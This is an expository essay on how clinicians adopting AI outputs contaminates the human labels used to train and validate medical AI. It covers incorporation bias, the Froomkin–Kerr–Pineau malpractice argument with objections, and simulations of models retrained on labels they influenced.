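# Loss of Independent Human Judgment as Ground Truth for Training and Validating AI

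## Labels, reference standards and why independence matters

AI systems that read medical scans, predict illness or sort legal documents mostly learn from human judgments. Developers gather cases that professionals have already decided, train a model to reproduce those decisions, and test it against other decisions of the same kind. The answer attached to a case, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", is its label. The labels that developers treat as correct, whether or not they are, make up the ground truth.

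All of this assumes that people keep forming their own judgments. A radiologist who reads a scan with the AI's answer on the screen may adopt that answer, and the record will attribute it to the radiologist. Models later trained on such records may inherit the errors of earlier ones, and tests against the same records may not reveal this. A 2019 article on malpractice law developed this worry into a full argument. The strength of that argument depends on where labels come from and how a test is affected when the AI's output has shaped the answers used to score it.

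### How a model learns from labels

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is a convenient example because screening programmes produce hundreds of thousands of eye photographs, which trained graders judge. A grader decides whether a photograph shows "referable" disease, meaning disease serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) studied an algorithm trained to make the same decision, using 71,043 photographs from 36 eye departments.

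The method is called supervised learning. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers that takes in a photograph and produces a score for referable disease. The training procedure takes a batch of photographs (32 in this case), compares the model's scores with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this with new batches until it has gone through the whole collection, usually many times. The procedure includes no definition of retinopathy, and the model learns what counts as disease only from the labels, so if graders consistently make the same mistake, the model will learn it as part of what "referable" means.

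Developers test a model on cases they kept out of training. For this algorithm, those were 106,244 photographs from three other studies. The results are usually summarised as sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of disease-free cases that it passes as clear. To compute either, someone has to establish which patients have the disease, and the best available method of doing so is called the reference standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) notes that CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, has replaced the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" because a label may itself be uncertain.

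### Four sources of labels

Expert opinion is the usual source. In the Lifeline Express, the Chinese national screening programme from which Wang and colleagues took their photographs, one grader assessed every image. Another grader then looked at all the positives and at a random 15% of the negatives, and a third settled any disagreement. The scheme is quick and fairly cheap, but a diseased eye that the first grader passed as clear had an 85% chance of never getting a second look. Experts also disagree with each other. Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed AI that looks for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the root of a tooth, and cite two specialists who read 1,717 dental X-rays and differed on 22% of the teeth. Of the 44 AI studies that they collected, 33 took their labels from a person's reading of the very image that the model received. (They describe their own collection, and make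 no claim about the whole literature.)

A further test, such as a biopsy, an operation or a better scan, can settle what a reading leaves open. In teeth from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed, while cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional dental scan, showed 89%. Five of the 44 studies used cone-beam scans as the reference and one used tissue. Such tests cost money and some are painful, so patients tend to get them only after something has looked suspicious. This causes verification bias, in which the result of the first test decides which cases get a true answer.

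Developers can also base labels on what later happens to the patient. Two of the dental studies labelled X-rays taken before treatment according to how the treatment had turned out, three years later in one study and nine in the other. These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the image, but they record whether the treatment worked, not whether there was a lesion.

The remaining source of labels is the routine clinical record, which includes billing codes, prescriptions and diagnoses typed in at the end of an appointment. These labels are plentiful and cost nothing extra because clinics already produce them for purposes that have little to do with training a model.

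### One set of patients, three labels

In the preprint *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) tested how much the choice of label source matters. They defined depression in three ways in the records of 644,387 adults from a network of American community clinics. The first label came from the clinician's diagnostic code. The second came from the patient's answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with a score of 26 or 27 counting as depressed. The third required the clinician and patient to agree. For each label, they trained a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits) on 70% of the records and tested it on the other 30%.

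Clinicians' diagnoses often disagreed with patients' questionnaire answers. Among patients with the highest questionnaire scores, only 44.5% had a depression code. The three models performed about equally poorly, with an area under the curve between 0.62 and 0.64. This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen depressed patient above a randomly chosen patient without depression, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The five strongest predictors of the clinician's label were an anxiety diagnosis, race recorded as White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For the patient's label they were younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and the two blood-pressure readings. Race was a top predictor only for the clinician's label. This fits earlier findings that doctors are less likely to diagnose mental illness in Black patients, so a model trained on diagnosis codes partly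 learns whom doctors diagnose.

The labels differ in severity as well as in source, which confounds the comparison. Some 19% of patients had a code, but only 1.3% scored 26 or 27. The models were also weak, so their rankings of predictors deserve caution. The point about testing still holds, because Tonge and Adams tested each model against the kind of label it had trained on, and the results gave hardly any sign that the models had learned different things.

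### Why the reference must be independent of the test

A test that contributes to its own reference standard will look better than it is. This problem, called incorporation bias, predates AI by decades. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that it often arises when the reference is a clinician's judgment, because the clinician has commonly used the test to reach it. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes three studies meant to validate police officers' evaluations of drug impairment, in which the roadside sobriety test was both part of the evaluation and the standard for deciding who was impaired. A milder, related bias can occur even when the test has no formal role in the reference standard. A reader who knows that an ultrasound came back positive may search the follow-up scan harder for disease,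 and so find more of it.

Keeping the test out of the reference can make the reference less accurate, though. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial comparing two scans for bowel disease, describes this problem. The trial relied on a panel of experts for the true diagnosis, and the panel might overrate the scans if it saw them but get the diagnosis wrong if it didn't. Labels for AI involve the same tradeoff. An independent label is one that a person makes without seeing or being influenced by the output of the model it will train or test. A contaminated label is presented as human judgment, but an AI's output has influenced it. If the AI is good, the contaminated label may well be the more accurate of the two, but it is still useless for measuring how good the AI is, as a worked example shows.

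### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 retinal photographs, 100 show referable disease. The AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80 of the diseased eyes and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, 170 in all. A clinician reading alone has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and so flags 90 diseased eyes and 45 healthy ones, 135 in all. We assume their mistakes are unrelated, so the AI is no more likely to miss a diseased eye that the clinician misses than any other diseased eye.

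When the clinician's independent labels serve as the reference, the 135 eyes labelled diseased include 90 that are diseased and 45 that are healthy. The AI flags 72 of the diseased eyes (80%) and, on average, 4.5 of the healthy ones (10%). That is 76.5 of the 135, an apparent sensitivity of 57%. The same reasoning gives an apparent specificity of 89%.

The fall from 80% to 57% comes mostly from the clinician's false alarms. A third of the positive labels, 45 in all, belong to healthy eyes. The AI correctly classifies about 40 of these eyes as healthy, and each one counts as a missed case. Because disease is rare here, even a small error rate among the many healthy eyes puts a lot of wrong labels into the small group labelled diseased.

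Next, suppose the clinician sees the AI's answer and adopts it without an independent reading in 70% of cases, spread evenly over the 1,000. Call that share the copy rate, *c*. The apparent sensitivity becomes

(170*c* + 76.5(1 − *c*)) / (170*c* + 135(1 − *c*))

which at *c* = 0.7 is 142 out of 159.5, or 89%.

| Reference | Eyes labelled diseased | Of these, flagged by the AI | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
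|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 80 | 80% | 90% |
| Clinician's independent labels | 135 | 76.5 | 57% | 89% |
| Clinician copies the AI in 70% of cases | 159.5 | 142 | 89% | 97% |

The contaminated labels are less accurate than the independent ones. They correctly classify 83% of diseased eyes and 91.5% of healthy eyes, compared with 90% and 95% for the clinician alone. Yet the AI's score is 32 points higher against the contaminated labels. At a copy rate of 100%, any AI gets a perfect score, even one that guesses at random. At a copy rate of about 48%, the two distortions cancel, and the apparent sensitivity happens to equal the true 80%.

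The effect is even worse for a person who disagrees with the AI. A second clinician who is as accurate as the first, never sees the AI's output, and makes mistakes unrelated to everyone else's would score a sensitivity of 62% against the first clinician's independent labels. This is far below the second clinician's true sensitivity, but it is higher than the AI's 57%, so the ranking is right. Against the contaminated labels, the second clinician scores 49% and the AI 89%, which reverses the ranking even though the clinician is the better reader.

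In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The classifier was right 80% of the time on both positive and negative cases, and the reference was right 90% of the time. The classifier's apparent sensitivity was 50% when its errors were independent of the reference's, and 94% when the two erred on the same cases. In a more extreme simulation, Foody tested a coin-tossing classifier against a reference that was wrong in 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. The coin toss scored up to 0.65 on a scale where 0 means no skill and 1 means perfection.

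### Label errors in a national screening programme

The understatement also appears in real data. Wang and colleagues ran their algorithm on 736,083 Lifeline Express photographs and compared its results with the graders' labels. Its sensitivity was 79.6% and its specificity 91.6%, below the 92.5% and 98.5% that an earlier version had reached in the laboratory. They then gave random samples of the photographs on which algorithm and label disagreed to ophthalmologists who knew neither result. Of 880 photographs that only the graders had called referable, the ophthalmologists agreed with the algorithm on 560. Many of these showed very short-sighted eyes, and others looked normal. Of 2,710 that only the algorithm had called referable, they agreed with it on 140. The eyes that graders had missed often had scars from earlier laser treatment.

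This implied that about 1.2% of the labels in the whole collection were wrong. Correcting them raised the algorithm's sensitivity by 12.5 points, to 92.1%, and its specificity to 92.1%. As in the worked example, a small error rate had a large effect on sensitivity because graders had called only 6% of the photographs referable, and the study estimated that about 13% of those labels were wrong.

The design favors the algorithm because the ophthalmologists corrected only cases where it disagreed with the grader, and re-reading a disagreement can only improve the algorithm's score or leave it unchanged. Cases where both were wrong together still counted as correct. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the agreed cases and found errors in 5 of 200 positives and 1 of 1,000 negatives. If those rates held throughout, the corrected sensitivity would be about 90.5%, so most of the gain would remain.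 However, the error rate for the 632,457 agreed negatives rests on a single photograph, which is weak evidence.

### Errors in common without copying

Blinding the clinician to the AI's answer removes incorporation bias, but it does not guarantee that their mistakes are unrelated, as the worked example assumed. Alkhattab and Bokhary stress this distinction. A model and a person who read the same X-ray will both miss a lesion that the X-ray does not show, though neither has influenced the other. Suppose the clinician in the example still works alone, but the AI also misclassifies every eye the clinician misclassifies. The AI's apparent sensitivity is then 93% and its apparent specificity 95%, both higher than the true values, even though neither copied the other.

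Statistics offers limited help. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several methods of correcting for a faulty reference, and all of them performed poorly when the reference's errors were correlated with those of the test. A table of agreement between AI and label does not show this correlation. Detecting it requires an answer based on information that neither the AI nor the labeler used.

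Alkhattab and Bokhary give one case where such information existed. In an evaluation of 60 teeth, a commercial dental AI reached a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another evaluation, of 339 teeth, the reference was cone-beam scans read by two specialists who did not know the AI's results, and a product of the same family reached 47.9%. The evaluations also differed in patients, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the reference standard. Clinicians in the larger evaluation, working from the X-rays, reached a sensitivity of 65.3%.

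## The argument in malpractice scholarship, its premises and first objections

In the larger dental evaluation, the AI's weakness came to light because specialists had read better scans without knowing its results. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argued that medicine could run short of such specialists, and that American malpractice law would help bring the shortage about. Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr were law professors, at Miami and Ottawa, and Joelle Pineau was a computer scientist at McGill. They assumed that an AI would one day diagnose some condition measurably better than doctors, and worked out what would follow in five steps:

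1. Courts will come to treat use of the AI as the standard of care, the level of care that a doctor must provide to avoid liability for negligence.
2. Hospitals and insurers will employ fewer specialists to make that diagnosis, and fewer students will train for it.
3. Databases will gain few new diagnoses made by people. Most new records will pair a patient's outcome with the AI's diagnosis.
4. When a better scanner arrives, or doctors change their understanding of the disease, developers will need fresh labels from experts, who will be scarce or gone.
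5. If the AI misjudges some kind of patient, its records will contain nothing that reveals the error, and nobody outside may notice it either.

They call the result a diagnostic monoculture, in which a whole specialty relies on one mechanised approach. They describe the part about databases and labels as the most speculative in the article because it concerns events furthest in the future.

### How a better AI could become a legal duty

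A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States must show that the doctor fell short of accepted practice and that this caused the injury. For a long time doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had followed customary practice. Courts have gradually withdrawn that protection, and by 2009 almost half the states asked instead what a reasonable doctor would have done. Froomkin and colleagues trace this way of thinking to *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio to receive storm warnings. Tugboats did not generally carry one, but Judge Learned Hand found negligence because a whole trade may lag behind in adopting a useful device.

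Medical equipment has followed the same path. In 1910 a court in Washington State would not treat a missing X-ray as decisive proof of negligence, since witnesses had described X-rays as a matter of extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make a case. Courts can also keep a technology in use after the evidence for it has weakened, which is more troubling for an argument about undetected error. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that hope, but the malpractice verdicts continued.

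Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than earlier devices, because a hospital can send its images to a remote computer and needs no new machine or surgical skill. Even if an AI beats the average doctor, human readings continue as long as a doctor and an AI together do better than the AI alone, because the pair then becomes the standard of care. Those readings are at risk once the AI alone does as well as the pair.

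Later legal writers disagree about whether accuracy creates a duty. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts consult, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. The trade magazine Medical Economics (2025) describes it as a shift away from strict reliance on custom and towards reasonable care. The 2019 argument depends on a shift in that direction. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, expects that jurors may come to see following an AI as the reasonable choice. For now, she says, the safest course is to use AI to confirm a judgment rather than replace it. A doctor who follows that advice literally, by reaching a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, also produces an independent label.

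Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that an AI's greater accuracy does not by itself give doctors a duty to use it. She holds that doctors have a duty to adopt or rely on an AI only if their institution has endorsed it and the system is transparent enough for them to make an informed judgment about the individual patient. One of her reasons is that better average results can hide systematic harm to a minority group.

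If Berz is right, the legal pressure will build more slowly, and opaque systems may never become compulsory. The worry about labels remains, however, because Froomkin and colleagues say that cost could push hospitals in the same direction even without the courts. Berz's conditions also leave room for this, since a hospital that wants to save money has a reason to endorse the AI.

### From fewer specialists to missing labels

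On this account, hospitals will at first pay for the AI and for the same number of doctors to check it. They can save money only by employing fewer doctors, so each one will review more cases a day, until the doctors catch little beyond obvious blunders. Doctors will have less time for each case but no less liability. Eventually they will rebel, or insurers and hospitals will remove them from the process.

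Labels would suffer well before the profession collapsed. Overloaded reviewers who simply approve the AI's answers fill the database with contaminated labels. A hospital could keep all its radiologists and still lose nearly all its independent readings if they read every scan with the AI's answer on the screen. The argument therefore doesn't require the profession to collapse, and the 2019 evidence on that point was mixed. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of displacement by AI discouraged many students from choosing radiology. In the United States, however, diagnostic radiology drew its highest percentage of applicants since 2010 in the 2017–18 round of matching graduates to specialist training.

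Skill could also decline among people who do stay. Froomkin and colleagues cite Matthew Beane's study of robotic surgery, in which trainees took so little part in the operations that only a minority became competent. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* raises the same concern about judgment. It describes a hypothetical resident planning treatment for a complex fracture while an AI immediately supplies the classification and a surgical strategy. The resident may become very good at verifying answers without learning to generate them. This is a plausible scenario rather than a finding, but it matters for ground truth because an independent label has to come from someone who can generate the answer.

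Changes in the data create demand for new labels. A radiologist who can recognise a tumour on an old scan will probably recognise it on a sharper one. For an AI, Froomkin and colleagues write, the sharper image is completely new, so developers need a new collection of labelled images before they can use the new scanner. They also need one when doctors want to catch tumours at an earlier, smaller stage. If doctors revise their understanding of a disease, someone may have to regrade the old images. Developers also have to show that each new model is at least as good as the last, which takes a labelled test set even if training needed few labels.

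How serious this is depends on how many labels a developer needs. One melanoma system they cite trained on 100,000 images. At a minute per image, one reader would need about 1,700 hours to label them, roughly a year of full-time work. An eye-disease system they also cite matched or exceeded experts after training on 14,884 scans. The labeling time is therefore manageable, even with several readers for each image. A company would have more trouble finding readers with years of experience diagnosing patients if hospitals no longer employed anyone to do it.

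Companies might employ doctors to label data, since they need labels to sell the next model. Froomkin and colleagues grant that this is possible but doubt it. A company would have to pay these doctors through the long gaps between generations of equipment (the average MRI scanner in 2013 was 11.4 years old). It would also have to train them without patients, perhaps by having them diagnose cases in parallel with the machine, and attract people as able as today's specialists to a job with no patients of their own. This scepticism seems excessive for common conditions, because a vendor with a large market would pay a good deal to show that its product works. It is more convincing for rare conditions, where the market is small and a reader needs many years to see enough cases.

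### AI that diagnoses and AI that also treats

In the nearer of Froomkin and colleagues' two scenarios, the AI takes over diagnosis but doctors still choose the treatment. The main danger is a shortage of labels when scanners or definitions change. Developers could try to do without expert readers by linking scans to patients' later outcomes, but this takes a great deal of work and the outcomes may take years to appear.

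In the more distant scenario, the AI also chooses the treatment. This creates a feedback loop, because its outputs shape the decisions that later become its training data. The paper's example is an AI that always recommends a drug for a given type of cancer. Suppose the drug works for 60 patients in 100 and radiation would have worked for 75. The records will keep showing 60 successes in 100, and retraining on them cannot reveal that radiation works better, because nobody received it. Doctors can also change their goals, for instance by giving more weight to a side effect, while an AI keeps optimising the criterion its developers set.

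Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that medicine run by people has a similar gap in its evidence, because it is unethical to leave a control group of patients with a deadly disease untreated. But doctors criticise one another and often treat similar patients differently, which produces some of the missing comparisons by accident. A single AI used everywhere would remove that variety.

They also worry that feedback can strengthen an initial error. If police have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily, a system that learns from arrest records will send more officers there, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

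### What they do not claim

Froomkin and colleagues do not say that retraining a model on data it helped to produce must make it worse. They distance themselves from the economist Juan Mateos-Garcia's claim that "entropic forces" eventually degrade every algorithm. He had in mind mainly systems whose users have a reason to game them, and Froomkin and colleagues trust that users of diagnostic systems do not.

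They doubt that anyone could be confident that the AI was still as good as when it took over from doctors, though they think it would more likely stop improving than get worse. They argue that both law and medical ethics should require such confidence before anybody relies on the AI alone. They therefore favor a legal standard that requires a doctor's meaningful involvement.

This caution makes the argument harder to refute than a prediction of decline would be. An experiment in which some retrained models stayed accurate would not refute it unless a hospital could also tell whether its own model was one of them. The caution also makes the argument less alarming, since a model that stops improving at a level above the average doctor is still good. Whether that is a loss depends on how much better the next model could have been, which cannot be determined from the records of a closed loop.

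### Games and old models as substitutes for people

Some programs improve without any human labels. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no external training data. Froomkin and colleagues reply that Go has rules that a programmer can state mathematically, that both players see the whole board, and that success is easy to measure. The decisive difference is that diagnosis has no such scoring rule yet. A scan does not show whether someone read it correctly, so a person must still supply the verdict. Nobody wants an AI to learn by trial and error on patients, either.

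A more practical shortcut is to let an old model label the data for a new one. For example, a clinic photographs the same patch of skin with its old camera and a better one. The old model diagnoses the old photograph, and developers use that diagnosis to label the new photograph. Froomkin and colleagues accept that this can work, but object that a large and representative group of patients must undergo both procedures. This is harmless with photographs but exposes patients to extra radiation with X-rays and CT scans, so Froomkin and colleagues rule out the shortcut in radiology.

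The shortcut also carries the old model's mistakes into the new labels, including any it made because the old photograph was too coarse. If an early melanoma did not show up in the old photograph, the sharper new one enters the training set labeled as healthy skin. The new model may then learn to ignore the detail that the clinic bought the new camera to capture.

### DeLong's objection: people still judge the result

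The economist Brad DeLong responded to a draft of the article in a March 2018 post on the website of the research organisation Equitable Growth. He was not sure that he saw the problem. He wrote that a diagnosis assigns a patient to a category that people have specified, and that doctors later assess whether the assignment was correct, so they cannot be removed from the process. He expected trouble only much later, when an algorithm starts to report that patients with some diagnosis have done better under some treatment but cannot explain why.

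DeLong is right that people define the categories. "Referable" retinopathy means what eye specialists decided it should mean, and no AI can discover that they were wrong about the word. But having a definition doesn't settle which of 100,000 photographs meet it. His objection depends on the later assessment, and whether that assessment works as a check depends on which patients get one and what the assessor already knows.

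An operation may reveal that the AI wrongly diagnosed a tumour, but a patient whom it wrongly clears goes home. Froomkin and colleagues point out that the missed tumour may take years to become apparent, and that some patients die of something else first. A false alarm can also go unnoticed, because if a patient who never had cancer goes through chemotherapy, everyone may credit the treatment when no cancer appears. The later assessment therefore finds some false alarms soon and many missed cases late or never, which is a form of verification bias. Incorporation bias may add to this if the assessor works from a record that already contains the AI's diagnosis.

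The objection still narrows the argument. Where a different kind of doctor can settle the question by a different method, as a pathologist does with a biopsy, a radiology AI can be checked even without radiologists. But Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to replace consulting pathologists too, and DeLong's point weakens to the extent that they are right. The problem DeLong foresees in the distant future resembles their second scenario, so he largely agrees with them about treatment. They disagree about whether AI that only diagnoses already poses a problem.

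### What a less accurate person can add

Another objection is that if the AI is better than the doctor, developers have no reason to want the doctor's labels, because training a good model on a worse reader's answers would make it worse. Reports of superior AI have multiplied since 2019. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists comparisons in which language models did better than doctors at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment, though at least one used simulated examinations rather than real patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes studies in which doctors dismissed accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and reports the critics' conclusion that a human reviewer adds noise rather than signal.

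Froomkin and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that human decisions are valuable as training data only if they include a significant number of cases in which the person did better than the AI, and that such cases become rarer as the AI improves. They do not estimate how many there would be, but a simple example gives an idea.

Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and a person working without seeing its answers gets 150 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person will be right in 85% of the AI's 50 errors, or 42.5 cases, and wrong in 15% of the 950 cases the AI got right, or 142.5. The two will disagree in 185 cases. If a better test or an expert panel then adjudicates those cases, settling each one correctly, it will expose about 42 of the AI's 50 errors. The others stay hidden, because two readers who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question give the same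 answer.

The objection is correct about the raw labels. In the 185 disagreements, the person is wrong about three times as often as the AI, and a developer who adopted the person's answers would triple the model's errors. The person's answers are useful because they show which cases are worth checking. An adjudicator who checked 185 random cases instead of the disagreements would find only about 9 of the AI's errors.

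| Who or what picks the cases to check | Cases adjudicated | AI errors exposed | Cases checked per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | 185 | 42.5 of 50 | 4.4 |
| Person who copies the AI in 90% of cases | 18.5 | 4.25 of 50 | 4.4 |
| Independent person who also makes half of the AI's errors | 150 | 25 of 50 | 6 |
| Random selection | 185 | 9.25 of 50 | 20 |
| Independent person, with an AI that errs in only 5 cases | 153.5 | 4.25 of 5 | 36 |

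Copying destroys most of this value. If the person adopts the AI's answer in 90% of cases, spread evenly, only 100 independent readings remain, and they expose about 4 errors. The rate of agreement between person and AI also rises from 81.5% to about 98%, so a hospital manager who watched only that figure would conclude that the AI or the doctor had improved.

The person's errors also have to differ from the AI's. The abstract of the published article says that doctor and machine may at first do better together than apart because they might make very different kinds of mistakes, a clause missing from the draft abstract in Froomkin's blog post *New Paper 'When AIs Outperform Doctors'*. If the person shares half of the AI's errors, as in the third row of the table, adjudication exposes 25 of them rather than 42. If the person shares all of them, it exposes none.

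The objection is stronger in the last row. When the AI errs in only 5 cases in 1,000, an independent person still catches most of its errors, but the adjudicator must settle about 36 disagreements to find each one. That may be too many if settling each disagreement requires a biopsy or a panel of specialists. The example also assumes that an adjudicator is available. If the only people who can settle a disagreement are specialists of the kind that the hospital has stopped employing, or specialists who can see the AI's answer, the disagreements will go unresolved. Under a rule that defers to the more accurate party, all of them will be decided in the AI's favor, including the 42 in which it was wrong.

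The case for human judgment can hold even if people are no better than the AI, but only if they read some cases without it, their errors are partly independent of its errors, and something other than the AI can settle who was right.

### Which premises are empirical

The claim that courts will require the use of a superior AI is partly a prediction about judges and juries and partly a view of what they ought to do. Berz's disagreement is mostly about what they ought to do. How much confidence a hospital should have before relying on the AI alone is an ethical question.

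Researchers can test most of the other premises. They can measure how often people who see an AI's answer adopt it, which determines nearly all of the result in the examples above, and how much human errors overlap with the AI's. Experiments can show what happens to a model retrained on decisions it influenced, and whether an old model's labels can replace labels from people. Hospital and laboratory records can show whether independent readings are disappearing. Researchers can also measure how often, and how soon, biopsies, later outcomes or trials reveal that a person who departed from the AI was right.

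## Simulations of models retrained on decisions they influenced

Froomkin and colleagues left open whether retraining an AI on records it has influenced makes it worse. Simulation suits this question because the researcher can keep a copy of the true labels, which a hospital would not have.

The feedback loop has the same form in every study. Developers train a first model on patient data, *X*, and labels, *Y*₀, that people produced without it. Once doctors use the model, the next labels, *Y*₁, depend on both the patient and the model's output. Developers train a second model on *X* and *Y*₁, its output affects *Y*₂, and so on. The outcome over many rounds depends on how the output affects the labels and how faithfully each new model reproduces its training labels.

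### A toy version with retinal photographs

In the first section's example, 100 of 1,000 eyes have referable disease, and the AI flags 80 of these and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. If clinicians adopt every answer, the record used to train the next model will list 170 eyes as diseased, 90 of them wrongly, and 20 diseased eyes as healthy.

A retrained model may learn the old model's rule exactly. In that case, it and every model after it make the same mistakes at the same rate.

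A new model may also add its own mistakes. Suppose each new model flags 80% of the kinds of eye labelled diseased and 10% of the kinds labelled healthy, and its errors are unrelated to those already in the labels. On the next 1,000 eyes, the second model will flag 66 of the 100 diseased eyes (80% of 80, plus 10% of 20) and 153 of the 900 healthy ones. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy eyes that it flags, has risen from 10% to 17%. After many rounds, the model flags a third of the diseased eyes and a third of the healthy ones, no better than picking eyes at random. Yet every model in the series has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% when measured against its predecessor's labels.

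| Model | Repeats the old rule | Adds new errors, clinicians copy every answer | Adds new errors, clinicians copy 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |
| Second | 80% / 10% | 66% / 17% | 68% / 16% |
| Third | 80% / 10% | 56% / 22% | 62% / 19% |
| After many rounds | 80% / 10% | 33% / 33% | 57% / 22% |

*(True sensitivity / true false positive rate.)*

In the last column, clinicians read 30% of cases independently, with the accuracy assumed in the first section. That stops the decline, though at a poor level. If clinicians never copied the model, it would settle at 73% and 13.5%, because their own mistakes also enter the labels. Real models fall between the columns, because a new model trained on similar images will repeat many of the old one's mistakes and add new ones.

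### Wrong labels and changed outcomes

In the retinal example, the label is false because a clinician recorded a healthy eye as diseased. A model that predicts patient outcomes can also alter its future training data even when every record is accurate. If it predicts that a patient is likely to die, and this prompts treatment that saves the patient, the record correctly shows that the patient survived. Discussions of feedback loops often treat these two mechanisms as one, although they need different remedies.

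| Effect of the model's output | What the record shows | Is the record true? | What the next model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor copies a wrong diagnosis | Disease in a healthy eye | No | Eyes like this are diseased |
| A warning prompts treatment that works | A very sick patient survived | Yes | Patients this sick are at low risk |
| A gloomy prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment that would have worked | The patient died | Yes | Patients like this usually die |

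A better test could correct the first record. The other two are already correct, but they contain no information about what would have happened under a different treatment.

### Copied answers in intensive-care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the loop with records of 31,269 patients from the intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. All had stayed at least 48 hours, and about 10% died. The model predicted death from vital signs and laboratory results, and flagged patients whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold chosen to give an initial false positive rate of 20%.

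Adam and colleagues then fed the model new patients in batches. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed that patient's label to "died" with a set probability, which represented the clinician's trust in the model. It left all other labels unchanged. After each batch, they updated the model, reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% on the accumulated records, and measured the actual false positive rate on patients whose labels they had never altered.

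This rule is based on an example from *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an earlier article on the risks of medical AI. A doctor who believes a patient will die offers painkillers instead of treatment, and the patient dies. A false "will survive" prediction changes no labels, because the doctor keeps treating a patient who dies anyway. In the first case the patient really died, so the label correctly records a changed outcome. But the simulation treats the altered label as an error and the original outcome as the truth, so its arithmetic applies equally to a copied diagnosis.

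When clinicians trusted the model completely, the false positive rate kept rising as the updates continued. A simplified example shows how it can rise this way. Of 1,000 patients, 900 survive, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. All 180 are recorded as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors, none of whom the model flagged. To reach a 20% false positive rate on these records, the hospital must lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. The true rate is then 324 out of 900, or 36%, and another round raises it to 49%, although the rate measured from the records is 20% each time.

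In this calculation the model still ranks patients in the same order and only the threshold moves, so the area under the curve, which depends only on ranking, does not change. Adam and colleagues found that with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements, the area stayed stable while the false positive rate rose. They warn against using the area to compare models in service. However, the area did fall with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Resetting the threshold is not the root cause of the rise in false positives, because the rise was larger when the threshold was left fixed.

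The results depended heavily on the choice of training data. Updating on only the most recent batch produced the steepest rise, while refitting on all the data, including the original clean records, produced one of the smallest. Refitting on only the past year was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new computer system. In another comparison, a random forest trained on the first two years and never updated did much worse than one updated every year on clean labels, but better than one updated every year on altered labels. A hospital that cannot tell whether its labels have been altered therefore does not know whether updating will help.

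### Partial trust and the remedies

Clinicians who kept some of their own judgment slowed the rise considerably. Adam and colleagues tried trust levels from 50% to 90%. They also varied the clinician's own false positive rate from 1% to 20% and found that it made little difference. This suggests that even a mediocre independent reader is useful in the retraining loop, which is consistent with the previous section's calculation about disagreements.

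Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who trust the model less as its false positive rate goes up. This helped XGBoost but not the random forest. The random forest's threshold rose during the updates, so it made fewer false alarms on the original patients, and the simulated clinicians trusted it more. Adam and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on the uncorrupted training records because they could not measure it on the newer ones, and real clinicians may not have access to that rate.

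To detect a loop, they suggest checking whether the model's apparent sensitivity jumps after deployment, so a seeming improvement is the warning sign. How far the false positive rate rises before the test triggers depends on the amount of clean data. For an XGBoost model trained on only 100 patients, the test triggered after 40 new patients, when the rate had already risen from 5% to 25%. For one trained on 1,000 patients, it triggered after 440, but the rate had barely moved.

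Adam and colleagues then tried removing suspect cases before each update:

- Removing every new case that the model had predicted would die worked best, and came close to an ideal method that removed only the altered labels.
- Removing randomly chosen deaths, in proportion to how far deaths exceeded the expected number, worked nearly as well.
- Removing the predicted deaths about which the model was least confident did worse than random removal.

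The best method discards all the new deaths that the model predicted correctly, so the model can learn about new deaths only from those it missed. Adam and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on this dataset, where removing the predicted deaths improved the model even without a feedback loop.

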